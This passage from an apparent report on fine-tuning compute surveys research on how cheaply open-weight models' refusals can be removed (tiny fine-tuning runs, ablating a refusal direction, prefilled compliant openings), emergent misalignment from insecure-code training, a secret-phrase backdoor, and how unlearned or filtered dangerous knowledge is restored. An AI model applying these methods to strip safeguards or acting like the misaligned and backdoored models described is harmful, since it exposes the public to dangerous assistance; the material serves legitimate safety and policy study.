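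If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues therefore collected 1,000 varied prompts with responses in a consistent, helpful style. According to the tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these examples, which produced a strong instruction-following model. In the earlier worked example, a run with about this many examples used one three-millionth of the pretraining compute.

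*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared fine-tuning on the LIMA examples with fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from a particular task, such as the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark. The task-specific examples produced far better results on that task. This counts against the idea that a model only needs to learn a chat format, but it doesn't show that the examples taught the model mathematics. The examples may have brought out a way of working through problems that the model had already learned.

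In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part of alignment, which they defined as whatever a model can gain through changes to its final output layer alone. This part made up a large share of alignment but left out much of the improvement in reasoning.

Part of the dispute was about words, since nobody had said exactly what "knowledge" or "superficial" meant. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues offer a precise version. They define the complexity of a task, at a chosen level of performance, as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reaches that level. They then ask how long the program has to be if it can use a model's weights for free:

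complexity given the weights = length of the shortest program that uses the weights and scores at least the target

Such a program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples, or a small set of LoRA weights. The hypothesis becomes that, given the pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise require a very long one.

The programs they found were often tiny. Without adaptation, their three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, roughly the size of a short paragraph of text) raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised its score to 78.4%, and much larger programs added little.

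They also compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. On this account, post-training makes abilities from pretraining much easier to reach. However, the developers had included GSM8K training problems in the post-training data, which could explain part of the difference.

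Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that this definition accommodates much of the criticism. A few examples may produce a good score while an excellent one requires far more information, so any claim that adaptation is superficial has to state the target score. They also found that changing only the output layer gave poor scores for the length of program it required, which makes it a doubtful test of what is superficial. Their figures are all upper bounds, because nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program. There is also no principled length at which adaptation stops being superficial.

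The amount of information in a program is also different from the amount of compute needed to find it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the information in the finished program. A short prompt requires no training, while a compact set of LoRA weights may come from training on a large dataset. A low complexity therefore shows that a small adaptation might exist, but finding it could still take a lot of compute. There is a separate dispute about whether this account applies to reinforcement learning for reasoning.

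### Measuring improvement in units of pretraining

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may represent a very different amount of progress from ten extra points on a general knowledge test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts improvements into pretraining compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement as a given technique.

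The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is calculated from a model's scores before and after the technique is applied. If the model took C FLOP to pretrain, and reaching the higher score without the technique would take an estimated C′ FLOP of pretraining, the gain is C′ ÷ C.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score. A model with 10²³ FLOP of pretraining scores 50, and fine-tuning raises this to 57. On this curve, 7 points correspond to a factor of 10^(7/10), or about 5:

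C′ ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the gain is (5 × 10²³) ÷ 10²³ = 5

If the fine-tuning took 0.1% of the pretraining compute, it used 10²⁰ FLOP to achieve what would otherwise have taken another 4 × 10²³.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, without running new experiments. They looked for cases where a smaller model with some technique beat a larger model without it. For example, Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a model with under 7 billion parameters to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On several tests it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Where Davidson and colleagues had no such pair, they sometimes fitted a simple curve to the available scores. Their estimates include the following.

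| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of pretraining | Cost of running the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Training to use a web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Training on programming puzzles that the model wrote and a program checked | Over 22 on programming puzzles | 0.04% | Unchanged |
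| Training a verifier to pick the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training to use several tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some tests, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions, with human feedback (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, over 130 on some language tests, none on many others | 0.31% | Unchanged |
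| Training on a larger model's explanations (Orca) | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | About 5 on science and technology, over 67 on harder mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques they studied had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the pretraining compute. But the table mixes elicitation with acquisition. Asking for step-by-step reasoning requires no training, so it can only draw on what the model already has. InstructGPT showed an enormous gain on following instructions but none on many other tests, which looks more like a change in how the model responds than a broad increase in ability. Minerva is a better candidate for acquisition. Its developers used by far the most fine-tuning compute in the table, and Greenblatt and colleagues cite it as a very large run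 that taught a model new capabilities.

The compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on the benchmark. If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute added only 2 points instead of 10 in the worked example, the same 7-point improvement would have a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(7/2), or about 3,200, although the fine-tuned model would be no better. If the curve levelled off at 55 points, no amount of pretraining would reach 57, and the gain would have no meaningful value. Some real tasks have this kind of limit. For example, more pretraining alone won't let a model run code or look up today's news without access to the necessary software.

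The estimates for Minerva show how much the figures can vary. Using a fitted curve, Davidson and colleagues put its gain at 1,700 on a set of competition mathematics problems but only 5 on GSM8K. When Minerva also generated many solutions and chose the most common answer, the competition figure rose to 1.2 million. They say some of these estimates seem implausibly high. Researchers may also choose benchmarks on which their techniques do especially well, and some of the larger models in these comparisons had too little training data for their size, which inflates the apparent gain from the technique. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but consider the estimates informative taken together. Even a reliable figure would apply only to the benchmark used to measure it, whereas more pretraining usually improves many abilities at once.

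Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, on three tests of science and mathematics. Part of this gain requires more compute for each answer, because o1 also spends more time reasoning before it responds.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of compute instead of a fixed number, though its evidence comes from pretraining methods, not fine-tuning. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the paper found that replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer that language models now use gave a gain of about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷. Extrapolating to the compute of the first transformers in 2017 gave about 91. Davidson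 and colleagues likewise noted that step-by-step reasoning tended to help larger models more. A gain measured on a small model may therefore be a poor guide to what the same fine-tuning would do for a large one.

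## What it costs to remove safety training

Removing a chat model's refusals takes very little compute. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly done it for a few dollars or less. Where they published enough detail for an estimate, the fine-tuning used roughly one ten-millionth of the pretraining compute. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, though recent experiments have produced conflicting results on how often this happens.

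### The first experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two leading chat models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, each on 10 to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then tested the models on 330 other requests, covering 11 kinds of use that the companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5. The rates before fine-tuning differ because each experiment used its own system prompt.

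| Model | Fine-tuning examples | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 harmful | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, a harmless instruction set | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
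| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly, another harmless set | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The ten-example run on Llama updated the weights only five times. Each model went through the ten examples five times, so if an example averaged 1,000 tokens (probably an overestimate), the model trained on 50,000 tokens. Even if pretraining used only 1 trillion tokens, fine-tuning would have used one 20-millionth as many.

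Screening the training data would not have prevented all of this. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no harmful content, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged them. Training on them raised the share of harmful answers to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama.

In the same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that the method worked on a model ten times larger. The fine-tuning used LoRA on a single GPU and cost less than $200, including generating the training examples. It reduced the model's refusals from 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%) to five (0.6%).

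Lermen and colleagues chose not to publish their dataset or exact methods, so we can only estimate an upper limit on the fraction of pretraining compute they used. At $2 per GPU-hour, $200 would buy 100 hours. If an A100 achieves about 150 trillion operations per second, as assumed earlier, that is 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model on at least 1 trillion tokens would have taken 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP or more, so the fraction is about 0.01% or less.

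According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing safety training took hundreds of GPU hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. With standard methods on one A100 GPU, it took five minutes and cost less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Newer methods reduced the time to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger one.

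These times allow a better estimate. Five minutes at the same chip speed is 4.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain. Fine-tuning therefore took about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the pretraining compute, or one part in 16 million. The fraction is almost exactly the same for a 70-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same 15 trillion tokens. Even if the chip had run at its full rated speed throughout, the fraction would only double.

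Most people who want such a model don't have to pay even this much. *Badllama 3* points out that the result of the fine-tuning fits in a file under 100 megabytes, which anyone can add to their own copy of the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

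### Why so little training is enough

Ten examples can undo safety training that may have involved thousands or millions. Qi and colleagues took this imbalance as a sign that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". Later research offers a more specific explanation.

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Arditi and colleagues found that a single pattern across these numbers, called a direction, largely governs whether the model refuses, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) draws on this finding. The model's knowledge of chemistry or programming is spread across many weights, but fine-tuning only has to disturb this one pattern to stop the refusals. Some methods remove the pattern from the weights directly, without any training.

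Each token in an answer depends on the ones before it, so an answer usually continues the way it starts, and one that opens with an apology usually becomes a refusal. Lermen and colleagues tested this on unmodified Llama 2-Chat models, which refused almost everything. When the prompt included the opening of a compliant answer and left out the usual standing instructions, the refusal rate fell to between 35% and 55%. Fine-tuning can therefore have a large effect by changing only how answers begin.

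Both explanations fit the way the effect spreads to kinds of requests that weren't in the training data. Lermen and colleagues trained their model on no copyright requests, but it stopped refusing most of those too, as one would expect if the training had weakened a general tendency to refuse.

### How current open-weight models hold up

The early experiments used different models, tests and training methods, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) ran a common set of tests on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, mainly from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The paper covered nine kinds of tampering: two forms of harmless fine-tuning, six forms of harmful fine-tuning, and one method that disturbs a model's internal processing while it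 runs.

For each combination of model and tampering method, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An altered model counted only if it also kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

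All 21 models failed at least one of the tests badly. Each model's highest harmfulness score was above 0.74, and the ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Some models were already fairly permissive (the assistant version of Mistral 7B scored 0.64 before any tampering), so a high final score doesn't always mean that tampering had a large effect. LoRA was almost as effective as full fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.81 compared with 0.82.

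The requirement to keep 90% of general ability matters because, without it, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. A model that damaged may comply with any request, but its answers probably aren't much use. The other results show that an attacker can usually avoid this damage by trying several configurations. Forty runs the size of the five-minute run in *Badllama 3* would still use only one part in 400,000 of the pretraining compute, though testing the resulting models would take more compute.

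Post-training did not consistently make models easier or harder to tamper with. After tampering, post-trained Qwen models generally produced less harmful answers than Qwen models that had only been pretrained. Llama models showed the opposite pattern, apparently because the post-trained versions wrote better answers once they complied.

### What the altered models know, and how size matters

People often respond to these findings by saying that removing refusals adds no knowledge, and the evidence supports this. Lermen and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.62 on MMLU before the fine-tuning and 0.63 after. Dombrowski and colleagues tested the point more directly with the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. The questions are mild enough that models rarely refuse them, and the researchers recorded the model's most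 likely choice even when it would have refused. Removing the safeguards did not significantly change accuracy.

The original Llama 3 models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while versions with the safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply accuracy by compliance to get what they call effective dangerous capabilities. They define the safety gap as the difference in this figure before and after removing the safeguards.

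The gap grows with the size of the model. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that both comply with 4% of dangerous requests before tampering and 90% afterwards:

| Model size | Accuracy | Effective capability before | Effective capability after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
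| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

In this example the larger model has the wider gap only because it contains more knowledge, and its refusals are no easier to remove. Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller set of trials with LoRA, where the larger models reached higher harmfulness scores. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, against 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama 3 scored 0.93 at 70 billion parameters, against 0.83 at 8 billion.

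The product is a rough measure. The questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would get 25% right and, at 90% compliance, have an "effective capability" of 0.23. A correct multiple-choice answer also falls far short of usable instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their figure will be too high if a model handles real dangerous requests less well than the harmless test questions.

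Fine-tuning also caused losses that multiple-choice tests did not detect. A judge rated the fine-tuned models' written answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points below those of the original models, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing the refusal pattern without training caused little or no loss. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a separate summary of the project, notes that the project's small datasets may not bring out everything an altered model can do.

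The reply correctly describes what is in the weights, but not how much a user can get out of them. If a large model contains dangerous knowledge but is trained to withhold it, a five-minute fine-tuning run can make that knowledge available without adding to it. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the original models, with their safeguards in place, had roughly constant effective dangerous capabilities whatever their size. A developer who tests only the safeguarded version would therefore miss most of the difference between a small model and a large one. Whether someone who makes this kind of change should be legally responsible for a new model depends on what the law is meant to track.

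### Losing safeguards by accident

Most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to weaken its refusals. The 2023 results on Alpaca and Dolly suggested that they might do so anyway, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take speech and other sound as input. It is less clear how much safety a model loses in an ordinary fine-tuning run.

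*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports one of the largest effects. After full fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, one model's compliance with harmful requests in a standard test rose from 0% to 83%. This was partly because some examples pushed the weights in a direction that conflicted with the earlier safety training. Leaving out the most conflicting examples reduced compliance to 54.2%, so even the less conflicting ones greatly weakened the model's safety training.

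Vishnubhotla and colleagues found much smaller effects in their LoRA experiments on everyday tasks. Safety generally got worse during the first one or two passes through the training data, then recovered. Both 8-billion-parameter models typically ended about as safe as they had started. Before fine-tuning, 5.1% of the Llama model's answers to unsafe questions were harmful, compared with 3.6% to 7.8% for the versions that did best on each of four tasks. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model became safer when trained on school mathematics, with harmful answers falling from 27.0% to 8.5%, while the smallest Llama generally became less safe.

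The results may differ because one experiment used full fine-tuning and the other used LoRA, or because they started from different models. The length of the run may also matter, since a short run could stop when safety is at its worst. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers with more training.

The measured effect of fine-tuning on safety also depends on the test. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Llama on school mathematics, it became safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. As described earlier, their judge tended to mark meaningless one-letter replies as unsafe, which inflated some of the other scores.

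Hossain and colleagues also recorded more harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.35 for the assistant version of Llama 3 8B. But even for harmless fine-tuning, they chose the configuration that produced the most harmful answers, so their score shows how badly an unlucky developer could do. A developer who picks the version that performs best on the task should expect results closer to those of Vishnubhotla and colleagues. Harmless fine-tuning can destroy safeguards but often doesn't, and neither its size nor its content reliably predicts which will happen.

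A developer also can't easily screen for the problem in advance. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) observes that filters can catch openly harmful examples but miss the harmless ones that damage safety. One possible cause it surveys is similarity between the new data and the original safety data. Another is that a model is safe only within a limited region of possible weights, and training for another purpose can push it out of that region.

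### Emergent misalignment

The altered models described so far mostly did what users asked. In emergent misalignment, narrow training makes a model behave badly on subjects the training never covered. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models wrote insecure code as expected, but also began to answer general questions in toxic and otherwise troubling ways.

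The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* reports misaligned behaviour in up to 50% of cases. In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the examples presented it as educational. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change. The models may have learned something about the kind of assistant that would add security holes to a user's program without saying so.

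More recent models show the effect too. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, each in its original form, after training on insecure code, and after matched training on secure code. Each version answered eight open-ended questions 30 times. Alignment scores fell after the insecure-code training in all four models. The two Qwen models were trained only with LoRA, so the effect doesn't depend on changing every weight.

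Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the degree of this broad misalignment varied between questions. The model's internal activity on each question before the narrow training partly predicted which answers would be misaligned, which suggests that some of the variation comes from the starting model.

A model can also look normal on standard tests but misbehave elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with examples of good behaviour. The models appeared aligned on the usual questions whatever the mixture. They still gave misaligned answers when the prompt involved coding, and did so more often as the share of insecure code in the training data rose.

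Qi and colleagues produced a similar result on purpose in 2023. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of their ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% of those containing a secret phrase. Tests of a derivative model can therefore miss a change if they don't include the context that triggers it.

### What defences achieve

The company behind a closed model controls the fine-tuning, so it can add safety examples to whatever a customer submits. In the 2023 experiments, adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still far above the original 1.8%.

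Well-meaning users of open-weight models can try to preserve a model's safety training with SafeLoRA, which adjusts the LoRA weights after fine-tuning. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on school mathematics, the safest version reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy on the mathematics also fell from 68% to 50%. Another version reduced harmful answers to 3.2% and kept nearly all the accuracy. On one science task, the method made the larger Qwen model less accurate and less safe. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) proposes another way to preserve safeguards during fine-tuning.

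Someone who wants to remove the refusals can leave this precaution out, so the developer of an open-weight model has to build any protection into the weights before release. Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three 8-billion-parameter models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Four of the seven changed the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, and the harmful answers largely persisted.

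TAR, which simulates attacks during training, did slightly better. The version its developers released lowered the worst harmfulness score for Llama 3 8B from 0.88 to 0.76. But the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the original model.

Defences worked better against a much weaker attack that used little training and only a small share of harmful data. Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence, Booster, specifically for that attack. It then reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. Defences like this might help with accidents or small amounts of bad data. The tuned versions still ended with harmfulness scores of at least 0.82 against the full-strength LoRA attack.

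Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them require substantial resources. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but independent testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

Even the larger claims for these defences amount to little compute. If each step covers 16 examples of 1,000 tokens, 300 steps come to about 5 million tokens, or one three-millionth of the 15 trillion in the worked example. A defence that actually held for 10,000 steps would force an attacker to use about one part in 94,000 of the pretraining compute. To raise that to a third, it would have to last for more than 300 million steps. Some researchers have therefore turned to keeping dangerous knowledge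 out of the weights, so that an attacker who removes the refusals gets less of it.

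## What it costs to restore knowledge that was filtered out or unlearned

A developer can try to keep knowledge of a topic out of an open-weight model by filtering documents about it from the pretraining data, or by unlearning, which trains the finished model to lose that knowledge. Unlearned knowledge usually comes back after very little fine-tuning, often on text unrelated to the topic. Filtered knowledge is harder to restore, but even the largest fine-tuning run described below used less than 0.5% as many tokens as pretraining.

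### Was the knowledge hidden or absent?

A model that fails a test after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or the knowledge may still be in its weights, as it was in the password-locked models. If it is still there, training the model on other data may bring it back.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have unlearned, then tested it on the others, which could not be guessed from the first group. For facts learned in pretraining, the model regained 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning. The fine-tuning could not have taught it the tested facts, so most of them must still have been in the weights.

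Other early results were similar. RMU, a leading unlearning method, trains a model to scramble its internal activity on text about the forbidden topic and process other text as before. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, fine-tuned an RMU model on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the suppressed capabilities. Removing refusals takes about as little training. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, also restored almost all of the original performance by training on unrelated data. In some cases, rephrasing a question or putting five worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy more than tenfold without any training.

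O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested circuit breaking, another method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a particular topic comes up. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on harmless text unrelated to biology. The same training did not restore the knowledge in models whose pretraining data had been filtered to exclude it, as one would expect if it was absent.

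Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how quickly models learn medicine after filtering or unlearning, using it as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model that had unlearned medicine with RMU needed about two thirds as many tokens as one pretrained without medical documents, and a thirteenth as many as one pretrained on data with individual medical words and phrases removed. The unlearned model started out much worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models, but it improved steeply almost as soon as training began.

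Fast relearning is weaker evidence that knowledge was still present in a model than the return of facts the fine-tuning didn't teach. A model might relearn a subject quickly because it already had the knowledge, or because the subject is easy for a model that knows related things. A dispute about the best-known filtering experiment centres on this ambiguity.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which were higher quality and included more specialist text. The models differed in how much weapons-related biology text the researchers had filtered out of the training data.

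The filter flags any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The "strong" version removes every flagged document, or 8 to 9% of the total. The "weak" version does the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the last stage it uses a small classifier to keep the flagged documents that are harmless. On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

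Filtering takes little compute compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive version, which uses the classifier throughout, takes 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% of the compute for training the model. Their training figure includes calculations repeated to save memory. Excluding those, as the 6 × P × D formula does, raises the share to about 1.2%.

The effect was measured on two versions of the biology part of WMDP. One shows the model the four options but leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. Guessing would score 25% on either.

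| Filter | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

When the options were hidden, the filtered models scored close to chance, and their general ability barely declined. But the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on the harder form of the test, so there was little knowledge for the filter to keep out or for fine-tuning to restore.

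O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models on about 24,000 research papers from the field that the test questions cover, going through the set twice, with two runs of full fine-tuning and two of LoRA. The filtered models resisted for the whole length of the runs, up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This was more than ten times as much as the models protected by post-training methods could withstand. As a fraction of pretraining, the budget was

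305 million ÷ 550 billion = 0.00055, or 0.055%

That is one part in 1,800, which is about 9,000 times the fraction used to remove Llama 3's refusals in five minutes, but only 1/600 of the European Commission's one-third criterion.

The models withstood 305 million tokens of training, so we don't know how much would have been enough. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, nonetheless treat that figure as the amount needed to recover the lost performance, and estimate that one such run would cost about $50. Even if recovery takes more training, anyone who could afford that run could afford one several times longer, as O'Brien and colleagues concede. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than compute, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

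Their own results support the idea that the choice of data matters. Fine-tuning on 80,000 of the most relevant documents that the filter had removed raised the models' scores less than fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the research papers. Two runs with the same compute fraction can therefore restore different amounts of knowledge.

### Supplying the information in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with a summary of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. A model connected to a search engine could find such text by itself, without any fine-tuning compute.

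The filter had removed facts but left intact the models' ability to read a scientific passage and answer questions about it. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented them from doing this for the filtered topic, because it disrupted their processing of the topic even when the answer was in the prompt. No combination of defences held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

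Filtering toxic text out of a model's training data does not consistently make it harder to turn the model toxic through fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which don't depend on specific knowledge.

### Does the resistance come from missing knowledge?

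In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation for these results. They argue that different sets of weights can produce identical outputs, but some learn faster than others. If so, a filtered model might be slow to relearn partly because of which of these sets it happens to have.

They demonstrated this on the Deep Ignorance models. Their adjustment rescales some weights in ways that cancel out, so the model gives the same answers as before but responds differently to further training. They then fine-tuned each version on 1,172 questions from the WMDP biology test, in 293 updates, and tested it on 100 held-out questions. The table gives the average and standard deviation of three runs.

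| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% ± 1.8 | 60.0% ± 2.2 |
| Filtered (strong) | 58.5% ± 5.0 | 45.3% ± 4.1 |
| Filtered, adjusted to learn faster | 69.3% ± 4.4 | 54.0% ± 5.0 |
| Unfiltered, adjusted to learn more slowly | 61.5% ± 7.6 | 42.7% ± 5.4 |

After the adjustment, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. A different adjustment made the unfiltered model, which had lost no knowledge, look about as resistant as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the published resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", the way the weights are represented.

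The held-out results give less support to that conclusion. A model can do well on training questions by memorising the answers, so the held-out score is the better measure of knowledge. On the held-out questions, the adjustment closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap. The remaining 6 points could be a real deficit or mostly chance, because with only 100 questions the sampling error on a single score is about 5 points. The reported standard deviations don't include this error, since the three runs used the same held-out questions and differed only in the order of the training questions.

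The comparison is also uneven, because Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but tested the unfiltered model only as released or slowed down. They argue that a claim of resistance should hold for the fastest version of a model that an attacker can easily reach. By the same reasoning, a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each model, and the unfiltered one might then be faster again.

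The test Rosati and colleagues used may not measure biology knowledge very well either. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP biology test, so they dropped the questions that were easiest to guess. Rosati and colleagues trained and tested on the full set, so a model could learn to choose long answers from the training questions. Doing so would score about the same as the unadjusted filtered model's 45.3%.

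The two experiments also differ in size. If each question averaged 200 tokens, the 293 updates covered about 234,000 tokens, or one part in 2.3 million of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues used about 1,300 times as many tokens, and trained on research papers instead of test questions. Nobody has reported whether the adjustment would matter over 10,000 steps. The underlying mathematics holds exactly only for the simplest weight-update rule, which Rosati and colleagues used. They note that other rules need their own analysis.

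Their broader argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose a model multiplies its input, which is always 1 or −1, by a single weight, and the right answer is always the input itself. If the weight is zero, the output is always zero and contains no information about the answer. Yet one training step can set the weight to 1, and the model is then always right. So even the complete absence of information doesn't by itself guarantee resistance to relearning.

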